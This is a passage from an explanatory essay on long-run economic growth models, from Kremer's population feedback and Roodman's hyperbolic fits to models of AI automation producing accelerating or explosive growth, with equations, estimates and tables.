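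*A note on historical economic growth*, a later essay about this debate, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole period since 10,000 BC, but the figures for the years before 1500 alone are too poor to support either hyperbolic growth or growth in a series of steps.

### Did better technology raise population or incomes?

In his regression, Kremer assumed that better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this link by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology by how long ago people in each country had taken up farming. Early farmers could support specialists who did not grow food, and places that started farming early had better transport and communications thousands of years later.

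In 1500, countries where farming had begun 1 percent earlier had about 1.1 percent higher population density, after allowing for land quality and other geography. Something else, such as education, might have caused both early farming and dense population. Ashraf and Galor therefore also estimated the effect using only the differences in timing associated with how many species of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication each region had in prehistory. This estimate was larger, about 2.1 percent.

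Income per person hardly differed. Among the 31 countries with income data for 1500, a 1 percent earlier start to farming was associated with 1.3 percent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 percent more income per person, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better land was also associated with many more people but almost no extra income per person. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

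This is what Malthus's theory implies, but the sample is small and the data have the problems that Guinnane describes. The population figures again come from McEvedy and Jones. If they estimated higher populations for countries with a long history of farming because they thought such economies could support more people, the result for density is partly circular. Ashraf and Galor got similar results with population figures from the economist Angus Maddison, but Maddison had copied most of his figures for early dates from McEvedy and Jones.

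The effect of early farming on population density also shrank over time. In the estimates based on wild species, it fell from 3.5 percent in the year 1 to 2.1 percent in 1500. In Kremer's model, a head start should grow if regions are isolated, because the larger population keeps inventing faster. A shrinking lead is easier to explain if late starters learned from their neighbours. That supports Kremer's decision to use world population for his regression, but it also makes comparisons between neighbouring countries a weak test of whether more people produce more inventions.

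### English wages and population since 1250

England's unusually good wage records make it possible to estimate productivity without relying on world population figures. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, started from the Malthusian idea that wages fall as more people work the same land. If productivity stays constant, each population size corresponds to a particular wage, so a higher wage than before at the same population means that productivity has risen.

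Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose steeply. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860.

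Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate of zero productivity growth for 350 years does not refute Kremer. World population grew by 0.6 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, and they calculate that in a Malthusian economy this requires productivity growth of only 0.4 percent per decade. Their estimate is not precise enough to rule out that rate. The same calculation for 1600 to 1800, when world population grew by 2.5 percent per decade, gives about 1.8 percent, close to what they found in England.

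The English figures do not show whether productivity growth changed in steps or gradually. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that average growth was constant except for two breaks, one in 1810 and an earlier one whose date they estimated, so even a gradual acceleration would appear as steps in their results. The earlier break probably came around 1600, but they give only a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680.

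Their results conflict most clearly with the assumption in Kremer's simple model that population adjusts instantly to income. In England, doubling income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, population would have taken 115 years to recover half its losses if people worked fewer days when wages were high, as one set of records suggests, and 356 years if they always worked the same number of days.

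A delay of one to four centuries in population's response makes little difference to Kremer's model in early history, when population took thousands of years to double, but it matters much more after 1500. With such a slow response, productivity growth of 3 percent per decade would eventually have doubled English wages even before industrialization. This is compatible with Ashraf and Galor's finding that more advanced countries were not richer, because income in the English model depends on how fast productivity is growing rather than on its level.

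Some evidence from Germany bears on the other link, from population to technology. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* finds that population growth in the half-century before 1871 did not push German wages down, and concludes that technology improved along with the size of the population. Population growth may have caused the improvement by creating larger markets and spreading information. But if technology had improved at the right speed for other reasons, the effect on wages would have been the same.

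The English estimates also suggest that land mattered more than Kremer thought. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land, ν, was 0.54 before 1760, well above the one third that Kremer considered generous. The exponent can be higher than landlords' share of income if extra workers are a poor substitute for extra land. With this estimate and λ = 1, Kremer's condition for acceleration, λ > ν(1−φ), holds only if 1 − φ is below about 1.9, compared with 3 using his value. By 1860, as coal-burning steam engines replaced energy from the land, the exponent had fallen to 0.29, which raises the limit to about 3.4.

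## What the history of world output shows

Once people start having fewer children as they get richer, population growth no longer tracks economic growth. World output is a better measure for the modern period. It also fits the theory better, because output pays for research and tools as well as children.

### Where the output figures come from

Economic historians estimate early world output by multiplying population by a rough figure for income per person. The main source for income is Angus Maddison, who published world figures for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and for many later years. He expressed them in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

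*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) extends the record to prehistory. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that this relationship also held earlier and applied it to Kremer's population growth rates, which gives annual income per person of $344 in 10,000 BC, $512 in 1500 and $722 in 1800. In his preferred series, he also multiplied growth since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. He called this adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published figures without it, including the three above.

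Roodman objected that De Long's relationship comes from a period when incomes were escaping the Malthusian limit, so it may not hold for earlier millennia. The relationship implies that income rose by a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. Roodman used Maddison's figures where they exist and $400, Maddison's estimate of subsistence income, for 10,000 BC. He filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rises and falls with population. As a result, his figures show a slight fall in income after the Black Death, although English wages rose steeply.

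For early dates, both series mostly reflect population. In Roodman's figures, population grew 260-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, while income per person less than doubled, so population accounts for about nine tenths of the doublings of output. The output figures for this period therefore add little to the evidence from population, and they contain the same errors. They add a great deal after 1820, because population has since grown sevenfold and income per person almost fourteenfold.

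### Roodman's model

Roodman started from von Foerster's equation, in which the growth rate depends on size, and added random shocks:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is world output, and B again measures how strongly growth responds to size. The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. The last term adds a small random shock, dW, at every instant, and σ sets the shocks' size. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, but he acknowledges it may misstate how much chance mattered.

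Kremer's regression had an error term for each period, but it did not carry the effects of a shock into later periods. In Roodman's model, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. The model can also handle uneven gaps in the data, which run from 5,000 years at the start to nine at the end. When Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates varied less than half as much as those from Kremer's method.

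He hoped that the shocks would make a finite-time singularity possible without making it inevitable, but it remained almost certain in the model. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47 percent. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is correct, and it doesn't account for the chance that growth follows some other rule.

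Chance matters much more in simulations that start in 10,000 BC. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the work, shows twenty of them. Output reaches infinity by 3000 BC in one simulation, but has still not done so by AD 5000 in others.

The table shows how the results change with the data. The preferred version uses one figure per decade after 1950, because yearly figures mix short-term ups and downs with long-term growth.

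| Data | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: 10,000 BC to 2019 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Early output lower, by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output higher, by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
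| De Long's output figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 0.56 | 2175 (infinite population) |

B is well above zero in every row, and Roodman's tests reject exponential growth. Large errors in the ancient figures hardly change these results, which answers one common objection to this kind of work. But every row relies on the assumption that growth depends only on size, so the table cannot test that assumption.

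Two other results suggest that the model leaves out something important. When fitted to data from 1 million BC onward, with yearly figures after 1950, it implies a 98 percent chance that early humans' economy would never take off. Roodman says that either humanity was very lucky or the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". When he fitted the model to income per person, income reached infinity before 6600 BC in the typical simulated history. The model is a single equation for one quantity, so it has no Malthusian limit to hold incomes down for thousands of years and then let them rise.

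Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable in both directions. To illustrate a collapse, he simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources that renew slowly. Growth accelerates as before, then resources run down and output falls to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation never change their behaviour as resources run out. The historical record supports upward instability better than downward instability. It contains setbacks but no lasting collapse of world output, so the simulated collapse comes from assumptions he added.

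### Hanson's phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described much the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He used De Long's preferred series, with different estimates before 10,000 BC. His simplest model adds several exponentials.

His preferred version combines an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y, like this:

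output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher value makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates a value of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land. He estimates 0.09 for the change to industry, perhaps because farming and industry helped each other.

| Doubling time of output | Exponentials added together | Hanson's preferred version |
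|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed phase from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error is 1.8 percent for the first version and 1.7 percent for the second, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. The phases have an advantage in this comparison because each version has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has at most three. The unnamed phase has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thinks it is there only to make the change from farming to industry slow enough.

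He forecast the next phase by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. In his preferred version, each phase doubled output between 144 and 246 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The precision is misleading because the range rests on only three ratios, and one of them compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

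The date of the next phase is even less certain. If the industrial phase had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming phase, the next phase would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson thought a new phase was likely within a century, if the economy can grow faster at all.

He also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth in output during the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's preferred series. His own preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

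That version has also fit growth since 2000 less well than the simple sum. Its formula implies growth of about 5 percent a year in 2000 and nearly 6 percent by 2020, eventually rising to more than 11 percent. In Roodman's figures, output grew by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, or about 4.4 percent with De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson's data include. The simple sum implies a steady 4.7 percent, which is much closer.

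### Why both models fit

The two models roughly agree on how much growth has sped up overall. In Hanson's simple sum, output grew about 1,700-fold during the farming phase and the unnamed phase after it, while the doubling time fell from 860 years to 15. A hyperbola produces the same increase in the growth rate if B is about 0.55, which is Roodman's estimate. But a hyperbola spreads the increase over every doubling of output, while Hanson's model concentrates it in a few transitions. Estimates for early periods are too few and too uncertain to settle which model is right.

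On a hyperbola, growth should keep speeding up as the economy expands, so a long period without acceleration counts against the model. In Hanson's simple sum, growth is normally steady within a phase, and that steadiness doesn't indicate when the phase will end. The next transition could be centuries away or never come, but if it resembled the earlier ones, growth would speed up far more abruptly than on Roodman's curve. In Hanson's illustration, a new phase first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

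### The last two centuries

The table below compares growth calculated from Roodman's data with the growth that his preferred equation gives without shocks. The last column contains ranges because output rises during each period.

| | Output, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year | Roodman's equation, growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4–0.6% |
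| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6–0.7% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 0.7–1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.2–1.7% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 1.7–2.2% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.2–2.8% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.8–3.5% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 3.5–4.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 4.1–4.9% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 4.9–6.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 6.0–7.1% |

The growth rate of world output rose for more than four centuries, with an interruption between 1913 and 1950, and peaked in the 1960s. It then fell and has not returned to that peak, although output was more than five times as large in 2019 as in 1970. Growth was faster than the equation predicts for most of 1820 to 1980, and has been slower in every decade since.

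Most of the observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulations from 10,000 BC, but this close fit is a weak test because he had fitted the model to those same observations. He therefore ran a harder test by fitting the model only to the data before each date and then simulating output at that date. Actual output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results should be mixed at random. Roodman takes this pattern as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and says that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

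World growth also includes poorer countries catching up, which can't continue forever. In the countries with the most advanced technology, income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration, according to Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In France, which Roodman uses to represent these countries, this growth slowed from 4 percent a year between 1950 and 1970 to 2 percent between 1970 and 2000, and to 0.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. American income per person has grown more steadily, but population growth there fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, so growth in total output has slowed.

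Hanson's simple sum fits the period since 1950 better than Roodman's curve does. It fits the two centuries before that less well, because growth rose over several generations. His preferred version accommodates this with an unnamed phase and a very gradual transition.

### How much weight to give 2047

Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using its recent growth rate. For 2019 it gives 7.1 percent, but actual growth was 2.9 percent. With B at 0.55, output must grow 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double. The forecast therefore starts from a growth rate well above the actual one and leaves out the slowest part of the acceleration.

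If we ignore shocks, the equation reaches explosive growth of 30 percent a year in about 2038. If we scale it down to match actual growth in 2019, it reaches that rate in about 2075, and output becomes infinite in the early 2080s. The later dates are not necessarily better forecasts, because growth in recent decades may have been unusually slow. But the 2047 date requires growth to more than double almost immediately.

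The forecast date has also moved later as new data have been added. The median was 2031 with data up to 2000, which was 31 years away, and 2047 with data up to 2019, still 28 years away.

The demographic transition is the strongest reason for caution, because it has weakened the feedback from output to population. A model like Jones's, with φ below 1 and falling fertility, can produce both the early acceleration and the later slowdown. Roodman's equation contains only output, so it cannot represent the weaker feedback. It is more useful for estimating how quickly growth accelerates when output increases the number of inventors than for forecasting when that will happen again.

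### Growth by constant amounts

Even steady exponential growth may be too optimistic a description of recent productivity. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that American total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.45 percent of its 1947 level. Because the same amount is added to a rising total, the growth rate falls from 2.45 percent at first to about 1.2 percent after 40 years and 1 percent after 60. In von Foerster's equation, adding a constant amount each year corresponds to a B of −1.

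Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to the data for 1947–1983, where both fit well, and used them to predict 1984–2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential's predictions were much too high. He then compared ten-year forecasts from the two models for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The straight-line, or additive, model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

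In this model, incomes rise by a larger dollar amount each year, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest in more capital. With capital's share at 0.3, output per hour grows about 1.4 times as fast as productivity. Incomes rise without limit, but their percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested the idea more formally. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the research equation.) The test starts in 1890 with a strong presumption of exponential growth and updates it according to how well each model predicted American productivity ten years ahead. The data were inconclusive up to 1960, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one. This is good evidence against exponential growth in American productivity since the 1930s. It is weaker evidence for an exact straight line, because the test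 could not rule out models with a slight upward curve.

The result also depends on what counts as productivity. Using a series that treats better education as an improvement in labour, Philippon found that recent productivity growth was slow even compared with a linear trend.

Jones and colleagues infer that φ is close to zero, which follows from the research equation if research effort is constant. But measured effort has grown by more than 4 percent a year. If φ is about −2, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, and λ is 1, constant yearly gains since 1947 would have required research effort to grow by about 3 percent a year. Philippon's straight line is therefore compatible with ideas getting much harder to find.

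It also does not rule out acceleration over longer periods, because the size of the yearly gains has changed. The yearly gain in the American data roughly tripled between the 1920s and 1950, which Philippon links to the spread of electricity. He finds breaks in British income per person between 1650 and 1700, when growth began, and around 1830. Percentage growth falls between breaks and jumps at each one, which could average out to roughly the steady growth seen since 1820. Like Hanson, Philippon attributes most of the historical acceleration to a few rare changes. His model cannot predict the next one, and without another change, percentage growth keeps slowing.

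## Replacing people with machines: how automation restores the feedback

Falling fertility broke the link from higher output to more inventors. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Coefficient Giving's report, describes how AI might restore this feedback. Higher output can still buy more machines, and if machines can do research, more output would again lead to more research.

Economists call an input accumulable if investing output can produce more of it, which is true of tools but not land. People were accumulable in Malthusian economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI able to replace workers would make labour accumulable again.

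Machines could also multiply faster than people, whose numbers could grow by only about 5 percent a year even at the highest birth rates in history. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy investing a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year just by building more machines, without technological progress, if a machine that does the work of an average American worker cost no more than about $15,000. They get roughly that cost from the price of AI chips at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. But this assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing, so a machine that also does physical work would cost more.

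### Capital and ideas that feed each other

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the condition under which this feedback leads to a finite-time singularity. (The two Joneses are Charles, of the research equation, and Ben, who studied the ages of inventors.) Their model has three equations:

Y = A^σ · K^(f_Y) · L^(1−f_Y)

dK/dt = s·Y − d·K

dA/dt = K^(f_A) · S^λ · A^φ

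The first equation gives output, which depends on technology A, machines K and workers L. The exponent σ measures how strongly output responds to technology. In the second, the economy invests a share s of its output in machines, and a share d of existing machines wears out each year. The third is the research equation, with machines working alongside S human researchers. L and S are constant.

The exponents f_Y and f_A come from a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks. Machines do a share f_Y of the tasks in making goods and a share f_A of the tasks in research. This formula assumes that more of one task can make up fairly well for less of another. If tasks are poorer substitutes, automating only some of them cannot produce a singularity in this way.

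If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by σ percent, which allows more machines to be built. Those machines raise output again, which allows still more to be built, but each round is smaller than the last as long as people do some of the tasks. If σ is 1 and f_Y is one half, capital rises by 1 percent, then another half a percent, then another quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. In general, it rises by σ/(1−f_Y) percent.

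The new machines also do research. Each additional 1 percent of capital produces f_A percent more research. Diminishing returns to ideas use up some of the gain. With 1 percent more capital, technology can be f_A/(1−φ) percent more advanced and still grow at the same rate as before. Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the whole loop:

γ = σ/(1−f_Y) × f_A/(1−φ)

If γ is above 1, each trip round the loop amplifies the original improvement, and the economy reaches a finite-time singularity. This is the same as

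σ·f_A > (1−f_Y)(1−φ)

This condition is also a version of the earlier one, λa > 1 − φ, for acceleration when research effort responds to technology. Here f_A replaces λ, and a, the percentage increase in capital for each 1 percent improvement in technology, is σ/(1−f_Y).

When f_Y, f_A and φ are all one half, the condition becomes σ/2 > 1/4, or σ > 1/2. The table shows what happens on either side of that threshold. Technology initially grows at 1 percent a year, nothing wears out, and the growth rates of capital and technology start in their long-run ratio.

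| Growth rate of technology | σ = 0.25 (γ = 0.5) | σ = 0.5 (γ = 1) | σ = 1 (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | 0.89% | 1% | 1.3% |
| After 200 years | 0.80% | 1% | 2% |
| After 300 years | 0.73% | 1% | 4% |
| After 400 years | 0.67% | 1% | infinite technology |

In the last column, people still do half of all tasks right up to the singularity. But an economy above the threshold may still take a long time to reach dramatic growth. Output growth reaches 30 percent a year only about 23 years before the singularity.

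The threshold can be much higher with other values. If σ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, automating half the tasks gives a γ of only 0.32. To reach the threshold, machines would have to do about 76 percent of the tasks in both goods production and research.

Putting an estimate of today's share of automated tasks straight into the formula would be a mistake, though. In Zeira's model, more automation raises both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the twentieth century doesn't fit that pattern, even though machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. They attribute the discrepancy to the tasks that remain hard to automate or improve, which hold back the rest of the economy.

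### Three proofs of the condition

The loop argument assumes that capital keeps up with output. When growth accelerates, capital falls behind, because firms built today's machines out of the smaller output of earlier years. A proof has to show that this delay cannot prevent the singularity.

The original proof by Aghion and colleagues failed at its last step. They combined several powers of A into A^(γ−1), but the exponents add up to σ + f_Y + f_A + φ − 3. In the example with σ at 1 and the other three at one half, that is −0.5 instead of 1. A negative exponent is compatible with slowing growth, so the proof does not work in that case. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, noticed the error and supplied a correct proof, which showed that the condition was right.

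Jones (2026) writes in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he had always suspected a simpler proof existed and had come to use the problem to test AI models. On 13 December 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave him a simpler proof. His prompt included the condition γ > 1, so the AI only had to prove the result, not discover it.

The proof begins by replacing capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−f_Y) and a = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out depreciation for the moment, the model becomes

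dk/dt = c₁ · a^n, where n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c₂ · k^m, where m = f_A/(1−f_Y)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and m times n is γ. Each variable's growth now depends only on the other variable. Eliminating k shows that, once a is large enough,

da/dt ≥ constant · a^η, where η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

This is von Foerster's equation again, with η in place of 1 + B. It reaches infinity at a finite date if η is above 1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1.

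The delay in capital makes acceleration much slower but doesn't change the threshold. In the example with σ at 1, η is 1.5, and by the formula technology must become 16 times as advanced before its growth rate doubles. If capital kept pace with output, technology would need to become only four times as advanced.

Depreciation doesn't change the threshold either. It removes a constant percentage of machines each year, such as 5 percent. When γ is above 1, new investment eventually grows without limit as a percentage of existing machines, so depreciation matters less and less. If investment is too low to replace the machines lost, their number may fall for a while. But technology is never lost in this model, so research continues and investment eventually exceeds depreciation.

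### Automating goods, research or both

Automating only goods production makes growth accelerate without a singularity. If machines do every task, output is simply A·K. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A in such an economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The growth rate of output is then

g + s·A − d

where g is the growth rate of technology. Suppose g is 1 percent, depreciation is 5 percent and s·A starts at 11 percent. Output grows by 7 percent a year at first and by 18 percent after 70 years, when A has doubled. The growth rate has no ceiling, but output is finite on every date.

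In the Unjournal's evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of published reviews, Trammell adds that growth would keep rising even if technology improved more and more slowly. As long as a constant number of researchers can improve technology without limit, the level of technology, A, eventually passes any given value, and the growth rate rises with it.

If machines do all the research but people still make the goods, f_Y is 0 and f_A is 1. With σ at 1, the condition for a singularity is then φ > 0. The US estimate of φ, about −2, is well below zero, although research on AI itself may face weaker diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with US parameter values, automating research alone would raise long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Progress could still speed up temporarily while capital moved into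 research, and some of that progress might go into automating the rest of the economy.

Automating both sectors completely makes the right-hand side of the condition zero. A singularity then occurs no matter how hard ideas are to find, as long as φ is finite. Trammell thought this should have been the chapter's headline result, and criticised Aghion and colleagues for not quite stating it.

This conclusion depends on the research equation being roughly right. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell considers rival models such as Young's, in which a larger population develops more products instead of improving each product faster. There may be a limit to how fast anyone can improve a product, however many researchers work on it. Perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. With such a limit, growth under full automation would be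 at most double exponential, because machines would build more machines at an exponentially rising rate. Trammell's best guess is that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas are getting harder to find.

### Kremer's condition returns

The case of full automation also leaves out land. If machines do every task but the economy still needs a fixed amount of land, X, output becomes

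Y = A · K^(1−ν) · X^ν

This is Kremer's production function with machines in place of people. The exponent on capital is 1 − ν, so 1 − f_Y, which used to be the share of tasks left to people, is now the land share ν. With σ at 1, the condition for a singularity is

f_A > ν(1−φ)

If machines also do all the research, total research effort is proportional to the number of machines, and λ replaces f_A. This gives Kremer's condition, λ > ν(1−φ). Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer used the same model, with people instead of capital, to explain population growth.

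| | Malthusian economy | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| What higher output pays for | more people | more machines |
| Share of land and other natural resources | one third in Kremer's example; 0.54 in England before 1760 | below 0.05, if today's share stays constant |
| Growth in research effort per 1% improvement in technology | 3%; 1.9% with the English figure | more than 20% |
| Highest 1 − φ that still allows acceleration, if λ = 1 | 3; 1.9 with the English figure | more than 20 |
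| Maximum growth of people or machines | about 5% a year | no fixed biological limit |

By this comparison, the feedback would be much stronger in an automated economy than it was in a Malthusian one. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's economy below 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu, using the American estimates and a model in which research uses goods, find that growth accelerates if the exponent on capital is above 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if the share of fixed inputs were almost 32 percent, more than six times the share of natural resources today.

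Even before research responds, the low land share makes growth much faster. Machines and output grow 1/ν times as fast as technology, as population does in Kremer's model. If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the land share ν is 0.05, output grows by 20 percent a year. In Solow's model, with capital's share at one third and a constant population, output grows by only 1.5 percent.

However, today's land share comes from an economy in which people are scarce. If machines multiplied and natural resources did not, resources might become more valuable and their share might rise. The production function rules this out by assumption.

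Machines that can do any worker's job could also hold wages down, much as population growth did in a Malthusian economy. Trammell and Korinek find that if land is fixed and machines are perfect substitutes for workers, wages stagnate when technology makes both workers and machines more productive, and fall when it improves only the machines. Average income can still rise without limit, but almost all the gains go to the owners of machines and land.

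Falling fertility weakened the feedback as people grew richer, and falling saving could do the same in an automated economy. Aghion and colleagues assume that people always invest the same share of output. In the other review for the Unjournal, the economist Seth Benzell argues that this assumption has little basis. In his models, young workers save part of their wages for retirement, and retired people spend their savings. Automation shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, many of whom are retired. Saving can fall so far that future output is lower than without automation.

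Trammell and Korinek argue that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. As technology improves, machines earn a higher return, which gives people more reason to invest. But they derive this result from the choices of a single long-lived investor. In Benzell's models, each generation plans only for its own lifetime, so this result doesn't rule out that falling saving could stop the acceleration there.

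### Why steady growth becomes unlikely

Growth can stay constant in the Aghion–Jones–Jones model only if two conditions hold at once. Capital must grow σ/(1−f_Y) times as fast as technology to keep its own growth rate constant, and (1−φ)/f_A times as fast as technology to keep technology's growth rate constant. In the example with σ at 1 and the other parameters at one half, these ratios are 2 and 1, so no positive growth rates satisfy both. The ratios are equal only when γ is 1.

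Roodman shows that this result is general. His model can have any number of inputs, each of which receives some of the economy's output and wears out by a constant percentage a year. If every input can accumulate in this way, constant positive growth requires the exponents to balance exactly. Otherwise, the economy typically either stagnates, with its inputs eventually shrinking as fast as they wear out, or explodes, with all of them becoming infinite at the same date.

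The usual explanation for steady growth is that it depends on an input that grows at a rate set outside the model, such as population in Jones's model. Full automation would remove the need for that input, so this explanation would no longer apply.

Roodman illustrates the two outcomes with an economy that has four inputs that can accumulate: technology, capital, population and education. Natural resources are fixed and have a share of 0.1. Research uses goods, and φ is −0.5. Each year the economy loses 3 percent of its capital, 2 percent each of its population and education, and 0.1 percent of its technology, which people can forget.

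He ran two simulations. In both, population starts at 1 and the other three inputs share a much smaller starting value, 0.03107 in one simulation and 0.03117 in the other. These values differ by about a third of one percent. From the lower value, losses outweigh investment and the economy never takes off. From the higher one, the economy hardly changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800.

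Roodman chose the higher value to produce an explosion around that date, so the simulation is not evidence about why the industrial revolution happened when it did. Most pairs of starting values this close together would lead to the same outcome, because such small differences matter only near the boundary. The boundary exists because technology can be lost. In the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, where technology cannot be lost, the starting point affects the date of the singularity but cannot prevent it if γ is above 1.

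### When automation depends on data

The models so far take the share of automated tasks as given. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), this share depends on how much data the economy has produced. AI systems need data to learn a task, and doing the task produces more data. For example, a company can train a system on recordings of its employees' calls, and the system's own calls then add to the data. Machines take over each task once they have improved enough to do it more cheaply than people.

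Farboodi and colleagues first keep the amount of capital fixed. Whether machines eventually do everything then depends on how well one task can replace another. If tasks are poor substitutes, the economy keeps doing those with little data because other tasks can't easily replace them, and they gradually produce enough data for machines to take over. If tasks are good substitutes, capital can concentrate on those with plenty of data, which then gain even more, and people may keep doing the rest permanently. But if a chain of links connects all the tasks, with data from each helping with another, machines eventually do everything in both cases.

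Even when automation is eventually complete, its last stages are slow. The share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, which is much slower than exponential decay. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time and stood at 10 percent after 10 years, it would be 5 percent after 20 years and still 1 percent after 100. People keep some tasks because machines with little data are too expensive, even if they can do the work.

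If the economy can invest in more capital, the same feedback produces a finite-time singularity. Farboodi and colleagues find that this happens even when tasks are hard to substitute, additional data quickly loses its value and machines wear out fast. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. The resulting output pays for more machines, which produce more data. Wages stagnate in the long run, as workers help to train the machines that replace them.

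The model needs no researchers, because data takes over the role of technology. It also assumes, generously, that data never goes out of date and that more data can make machines ever more productive at every task. If machines' productivity had a ceiling, building more machines under full automation could still let output grow exponentially, but the growth rate could not rise forever.

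## Automated AI research: how strong is the feedback?

Most of the models so far treat research as a single activity, but research on AI has an unusually direct effect on the number of machines that can do research. If researchers halve the computing power an AI program needs, existing chips can run twice as many AI workers. A better cancer drug increases the number of machines only indirectly, by making the economy slightly richer and so able to buy slightly more of them.

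Davidson and colleagues therefore divide technology into software, chip quality and everything else. In their model, the supply of AI labour is

AI labour = number of chips × quality of each chip × efficiency of the software

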